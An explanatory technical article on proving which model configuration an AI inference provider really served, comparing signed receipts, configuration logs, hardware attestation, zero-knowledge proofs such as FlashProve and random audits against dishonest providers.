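If the receipt for the insurance summary passes every check, the developer can prove that configuration entry 48,213 is in the log. The developer can also prove that someone with the provider's signing key claimed that this configuration produced the response to the request, both identified in the receipt by their hashes. Neither fact shows that the claim is true. *FlashProve-Next* calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

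A server running a smaller model can copy the hash of log entry 48,213 into a receipt as easily as a server running the right model, because a configuration has no private key to test. Web certificates have less of this problem. Whenever a browser connects, the server has to sign part of the opening exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, so an impostor who copies a bank's certificate can't use it.

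### Four dishonest providers

Suppose four providers each cheat the insurance developer in a different way.

| What the provider does | What the client notices | What the developer can prove to others |
|---|---|---|
| Serves a cheaper model but cites the logged entry | Nothing | That the provider made the claim, but not that it was false |
| Adds a system prompt that isn't in the log | Nothing if the receipt cites the usual entry, or a failed log check if it cites an unlogged one | That the provider made the claim, or that the cited entry isn't in the log |
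| Leaves out receipts for some users | The missing receipt, if the client requires one | Nothing |
| Signs a receipt today with last month's date | The wrong date, if the receipt comes with a live response | Nothing, unless the developer kept a conflicting receipt or timestamp |

Serving a cheaper model than the receipt states is probably the most tempting way for a provider to cheat, because it saves money on every response. *FlashProve-Next* lists several versions of this: switching to a distilled model when demand is high, lowering the numerical precision, skipping layers, shortening the context or reusing the answer to a similar request. If the provider does this only occasionally, users can't tell from the text. The receipt becomes useful if the substitution is discovered some other way, for example when an employee leaks the routing records. The developer then has a signed false claim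 for every affected insurance case, and the provider can't argue that it never said which model would answer.

An unlogged system prompt is just as hard to detect if the receipt cites the usual log entry. But if a user gets the model to recite its prompt, the response hash covers the recitation, so the provider can't deny sending that text. It can still say the model made the text up, but that claim would be weak if ten customers had signed copies of the same recitation and the provider then opened its commitment in court and revealed a different prompt.

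A client that requires receipts will notice when one is missing, but the developer can't prove to anyone else that it never arrived, because they might suspect the developer of deleting it. Counting receipts doesn't solve the problem. Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) has a sequence number that should rise by one with each receipt, but the number resets whenever the software restarts, and Tsyrulnikov warns that an unbroken sequence doesn't show that the set is complete. The developer's best option is probably to have an auditor send some requests from the insurer's account and watch what comes back.

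Backdating is most dangerous in a dispute. The provider could write a new summary that includes the missing exclusion and sign a receipt for it with the original date, nonce and tree head. Every check would pass. If the developer kept the original receipt, the two would contradict each other. Otherwise, nobody could show that the new receipt was false.

### What a failed check proves to other people

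Many failed checks convince only the person who ran them. If the summary doesn't match the response hash, the developer knows something changed, but anyone could produce the same mismatch by editing a saved copy. A wrong nonce or a broken signature is no more persuasive. To convince an outsider, the developer needs signed statements that can't all be true.

A receipt that cites a missing entry can prove that the provider made a false claim. Suppose the receipt gives the correct root hash for a tree of 48,230 entries but the wrong entry for position 48,213. The developer can present the receipt, the log operator's signed tree head and an inclusion proof for the entry actually at that position. Since each position holds only one entry, these show that the receipt is false.

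If the root hash in the receipt differs from the one the operator signed for that tree size, either the provider invented a tree or the operator signed two conflicting histories. An honest provider can show it was not at fault by producing the signed tree head it relied on, so providers should keep signed tree heads for as long as customers might keep their receipts.

Proving a broken promise takes more data. Suppose the provider deploys an emergency filter at noon, promises in its receipts to log the new configuration by six, and never does. A Merkle tree with entries in order of arrival allows a short proof that an entry is present, but not that one is absent, so the developer has to present the signed promise, a tree head that an independent witness dated after six, and the full list of entries up to that point. Anyone can then recompute the root and search the list. This would be a lot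 of work for a certificate log of over a billion entries, but it takes seconds for a configuration log of 48 megabytes.

With the receipt described so far, two receipts that appear to cover the same exchange but name different configurations don't prove that the provider contradicted itself, because the client chooses the nonce. A dishonest client could send the same request with the same nonce before and after a rollout and collect two honest receipts. If the answer is just "approve", even the response hashes could match. The provider can prevent this by adding its own random number for each exchange, as *FlashProve-Next* does, and repeating it in the opening and closing receipts. Two receipts with the same provider number and different configuration entries would then show that the provider, or someone who stole its key, had signed a contradiction. The number adds 16 bytes to the receipt.

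### When someone steals the key, or the provider says so

Suppose the provider announces on 10 December that a thief copied the key used to sign the developer's 1 December receipt for the summary. Because a thief can backdate forgeries, a court might distrust everything signed with that key, including the developer's genuine receipt. The effect is the same if the provider invented the theft. Short-lived keys limit the number of receipts at risk, but the disputed receipt may still be among them.

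The developer can protect the receipt by having an outside service timestamp it on the day it arrives. The service receives only a hash, adds the current time and signs both. With a Merkle tree, one timestamp each night can cover all of that day's receipts. A thief who gets the receipt-signing key on 5 December can't obtain a timestamp from 1 December, so a receipt timestamped on 1 December must be older than the theft.

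A timestamp shows that a receipt existed by a certain time, and the root hash in the receipt sets the earliest time the provider could have signed it. If the provider's servers cite a new tree head every morning and the developer gets a timestamp every night, the provider must have signed the receipt during that day. However, as Tsyrulnikov notes, an independent record of when a receipt arrived doesn't prove when the model ran.

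The provider might also falsely date the theft to just before the disputed receipt. A contract could prevent this by cancelling only receipts that have no timestamp from before the theft report, whatever date the provider claims. The provider would then be responsible for any forgeries that the thief timestamped before the report. That is harsh, but only the provider can guard the key, and the rule would give it a strong reason to report a theft quickly.

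For such a rule to work, everyone has to agree on when the provider authorized each key, retired it or reported it stolen. The provider can record these events in the log, and clients can reject keys whose authorization isn't there. The log also protects the provider in the way Certificate Transparency protects domain owners. If a thief uses the long-lived key to authorize a new server key, the provider will find an authorization in the log that it never made. Logging also makes false theft reports riskier, because a provider that reports a theft every time a customer sues will leave a public record of it.

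### Creating the key inside measured software

Timestamps and key histories protect the evidence that the provider made a claim. To learn whether the claim is true, the developer needs a link between the signature and the computation.

Hardware attestation can tie a signing key to specific software. When a protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software in it. The software then creates a key pair, keeps the private key inside the environment and has the hardware sign an attestation document containing the public key and the software's hash. If the hardware works as intended, only that software can sign with that key. Outsiders can read the code and confirm that, before signing, it hashes the weights and prompts it loads. A provider that wanted to label a cheaper model as the logged one would have to change the code, which would change the hash in the attestation document.

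Tsyrulnikov gives detailed rules for two types of protected hardware. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the software puts its public key into a free field of the attestation document. Intel's TDX offers only 64 bytes of free space, so the software fills them with a hash:

```
report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ protocol version ‖ connection key
                      ‖ receipt key ‖ session nonce ‖ platform evidence)
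```

The formula leaves out some encoding details. The connection key belongs to the encrypted connection, so the hash ties that connection to the key that signs the receipts.

Before treating a receipt as backed by hardware, the client must verify the attestation document with the chip maker's or cloud company's certificates and confirm that the receipt key is the one in the document. Without the key check, a dishonest provider could present a genuine attestation document alongside a receipt signed on an ordinary server. The client must also reject environments in debug mode and platforms with outdated or revoked firmware, and decide whether it accepts the measured software.

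One of Tsyrulnikov's rules for TDX is that the client must insist on the fields that identify the application. Those fields are optional, while the required measurements describe the platform. If a provider left out the optional fields, a client that compared only the fields it received would find no mismatch.

Large models run mostly on GPUs and similar chips, which AIR doesn't cover. On a machine with an Nvidia H100, a valid AIR receipt doesn't show whether the GPU is in its protected mode, and Tsyrulnikov forbids anyone to claim that it does. To check this, the client needs separate evidence from the GPU. AIR's hardware evidence also usually dates from when the software started, so it shows which software holds the signing key but not when a particular response was computed.

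Phala's *Receipt*, a documentation page for a service that runs models in protected hardware, describes a signed receipt that users can already download for each response. The company's gateway records a hash of each request as received and as forwarded, and does the same for each response. The insurance developer could tell from these hashes whether the gateway had changed either one. The gateway also checks the model server's attestation and forwards the request only if the check passes. It signs the whole record with a key listed in its own attestation. Retrieving the receipt requires the API key used for the request, so the developer would have to save a copy to show anyone else.

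Phala's receipt includes the name of the requested model but no hashes of its weights, system prompt or sampling settings. *Attestation report*, another page of Phala's documentation, warns users not to rely on what the software reports about its own source. Users therefore need to get a list of acceptable releases elsewhere, and a public configuration log would be a natural place to find one.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (November 2026) describes CORDE, a system that combines protected hardware with a log. The log records where users' data goes, not how the provider serves the model. An AI agent in CORDE can send a user's data to an outside service only after the log has confirmed an entry with the exact contents, recipient and reason. The log runs in its own protected environment, where it creates a key pair that serves as its identity.

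A provider could run two genuine copies of the log software, record entries in one and show users the other, and both would pass attestation. To prevent this, CORDE fixes the log's public key when the agent's software starts. Users check that key before sending any data and use it to verify the records they retrieve. A provider of receipts could adopt this design by having its measured software refuse to serve a configuration until one particular log had confirmed the entry.

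In a test of 723 agent tasks on an H100 in protected mode, CORDE's logging raised the average task time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. The comparison system also ran in protected hardware, so the test doesn't measure the overhead of the protection itself. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on an H100.

The hardware may be the weakest part. Tsyrulnikov states that a flaw in the chip, its firmware or its supply chain would void all of AIR's hardware guarantees, and AIR has no way to revoke a compromised platform. CORDE's design assumes that the hardware works and does not cover some attacks, such as those that infer secrets from timing. Hardware flaws matter more for receipts than for many other uses of protected hardware, because the suspect is the provider, which may own the machines and can open them up. If the provider extracted the hardware's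 attestation key, it could make any software look genuine. Renting the machines from an independent cloud company would make that harder.

Guo and colleagues note that only certain Nvidia GPUs offer the necessary protection, and that large-scale adoption would require costly changes to existing data centers. A provider with suitable chips could still send some customers to unprotected servers, so clients have to reject responses that lack hardware-backed receipts.

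### Proving the computation with cryptography

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and later proves, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given response. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, proving which version of a model is running seems technically feasible and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to check that the public is getting the same model that outside evaluators tested.

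Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a working prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a compact proof that shows a computation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs. Claude helped build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the key security guarantees, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

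Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these results for a version with weights quantized to four bits:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware for the prover | One H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
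| Speed, 24 requests together | 111 tokens a second |
| Speed, one request | 17 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 70 to 95 times as much |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds, without a GPU |

Constantin reports that the one previous system to prove outputs from Llama 4 Maverick needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about a minute for a single full-length request, or just under four minutes for a batch of 24. A provider could send each response immediately and the proof a few minutes later. That would suit the insurance developer but not software that pays claims automatically.

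Proving every response would take far too much storage and computation for a large service. At a billion responses a day, the proofs would take up almost 19 petabytes daily, compared with 265 gigabytes for the Ed25519 receipts. Razzaq reports that one commitment to the weights covers about 16 million requests and takes 39 minutes to make. At that volume, the provider would use one up every 23 minutes, so it would need two machines making commitments around the clock. Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

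Open models allow a method that needs less computation. In *Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, the client checks the server's calculations as they arrive. The server does no extra work, and the client stores 3.3 gigabytes of data for Llama 4. That data includes information derived from the weights, so the method doesn't suit a provider that keeps its weights secret.

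FlashProve's commitment covers only the weights. *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project by the independent researcher Liang Song, would also commit the provider to the number formats, tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It also aims to fix a mismatch in arithmetic. Many proof systems, including FlashProve, prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas providers usually serve models with floating-point arithmetic. The two versions can choose different words when those words are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then can't prove the response it sent. In August, the startup Attestable announced proofs with a similar restriction and a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

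In Song's design, the provider runs its normal software and records intermediate values as it goes. After the response is finished, it commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding error. A hash of the committed record determines which pieces to check, so the provider can't choose them. If half the work in one category is wrong, 105 random checks all miss the bad work with probability:

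```
(1 - 0.5)^105 = 2^(-105)
```

The provider could keep changing the record and trying again, but even with 2^64 attempts, its chance of success would be about 2^(-41). With three categories, the total is 315 checks.

The default settings would catch a provider that routes whole requests to a cheaper model. In a test of quantization, 68% of the committed computation fell outside the permitted error, well above the 50% threshold. But a provider could do just under half of the work wrongly, or take just under half of the words from another model, on every response without being caught. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work. Neither setting guarantees detection of a change to a few words, such as deleting "except for floods". Song accepts this limit because the design targets cheating that saves computing power.

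The design has other gaps. *FlashProve-Next*'s upper estimate for one small model is that a provider could skip 34% to 55% of the computation on prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens by ignoring parts of the text that barely affect the answer. Song reduced this to between 19% and 37% by checking an additional value. The first version also doesn't cover sampling settings chosen by the user, or separate models such as safety classifiers, which would need their own commitments. In one result so far, proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so proving responses from a frontier model is still far from practical.

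### Auditing a random sample

A provider that cheats to save money has to do it often, so an auditor doesn't need a proof for every response. In the system Guo and colleagues propose, the provider commits to the full-precision version of its model. With each response, it sends a commitment to the scores the model gave to possible next words. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, waits for the answers, then reveals its identity and demands proofs for those answers.

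To produce a proof, the provider runs the full-precision model over the same words and measures how far its scores are from the committed ones. Rounding causes slight differences even on an honest server, but a quantized or smaller model causes much larger ones. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the difference exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of words on an honest 16-bit server, 1.7% after quantization to 8 bits, and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter version replaced it. The auditor flags a response with too many large differences.

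Guo and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions. The last two columns below give the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of flagging at least one response, calculated with their formula from the lowest detection rate in each row.

| What the provider does | Share of cheating responses flagged | Audits if it cheats on 1 in 10 responses | Audits if it cheats on 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
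| Serves Llama 3 8B as 70B | 42% to 99% | 70 | 713,000 |
| Serves Qwen3 14B as 32B | 96% to 97% | 30 | 312,000 |
| Uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit (four models) | 1.3% to 10.3% | 2,300 | 23 million |

Guo and colleagues suggest 3,000 audits a day and would reject a provider only after more than three flags, since honest responses could occasionally be flagged. They estimate that this happens to fewer than one in 100,000 honest responses, but that figure is an extrapolation because none of the few thousand they tested was flagged. At that rate, an honest provider's risk of being rejected would be at most one in ten million each day. A provider that used quantization for a tenth of its responses would have at least a 30% chance of being caught each day and would almost certainly be caught within a month.

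The main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that a provider could cheat only the insurer, serve everyone else honestly, and pass almost every general audit. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognize the auditor, but both assumptions fail if the provider knows which accounts to treat well. The insurer would have to demand proofs for its own responses.

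Recording the scores reduced the servers' throughput by 1% or less. Producing the proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary serving, but the provider produces them only for audited responses. Guo and colleagues say their system works without trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel TDX environment. A purely cryptographic version would remove the need for this hardware but require more computation.

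### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra cost | What the user has to trust | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt alone | 265 bytes and well under a millisecond to sign | The provider | The whole configuration, but only as a claim |
| Hardware attestation | About 20% on an H100 | The hardware and whoever reviewed the software | Whatever the measured software loads and hashes, including prompts and filters |
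| FlashProve | 70 to 95 times the GPU time and 19 MB per response | The cryptography and the checking software | Weights |
| *FlashProve-Next* | 450 seconds of GPU time for a very small model | The cryptography, the checking software and the limits on rounding error | Weights, number formats, tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts and sampling rule |
| Random audits (Guo and colleagues) | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times the serving time for each audited response | An auditor the provider can't recognize and, in the prototype, Intel's hardware | Weights, numerical precision and the number of tokens billed |

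Hardware attestation is the only one of these methods that can already tie a large model's complete configuration to a receipt with tolerable overhead. To use it, a provider would also have to run its routers and filters inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the provider could change the answer after it left the measured software. The client would notice such a change only if the protected software signed the original response and the client compared that response's hash with the hash of the one it received.

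Receipts also make random proofs more useful. The provider signs the configuration entry, request and response before it knows whether the developer will ask for a proof. If the proof fails, the developer has the provider's signed claim to compare it with. A refusal to provide a proof is harder to interpret, so the contract should set a deadline for proofs and a penalty for missing it.

Suppose the insurer receives 30,000 responses a month and a system like FlashProve can handle all of them. Proving one response in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time for serving the insurer. If the provider used different weights for a tenth of the responses, 30 randomly chosen proofs would have a 96% chance of exposing it within the month. Proving one in 10,000 would reduce the extra GPU time to under 1%, but the insurer would need almost ten months to reach the same confidence.
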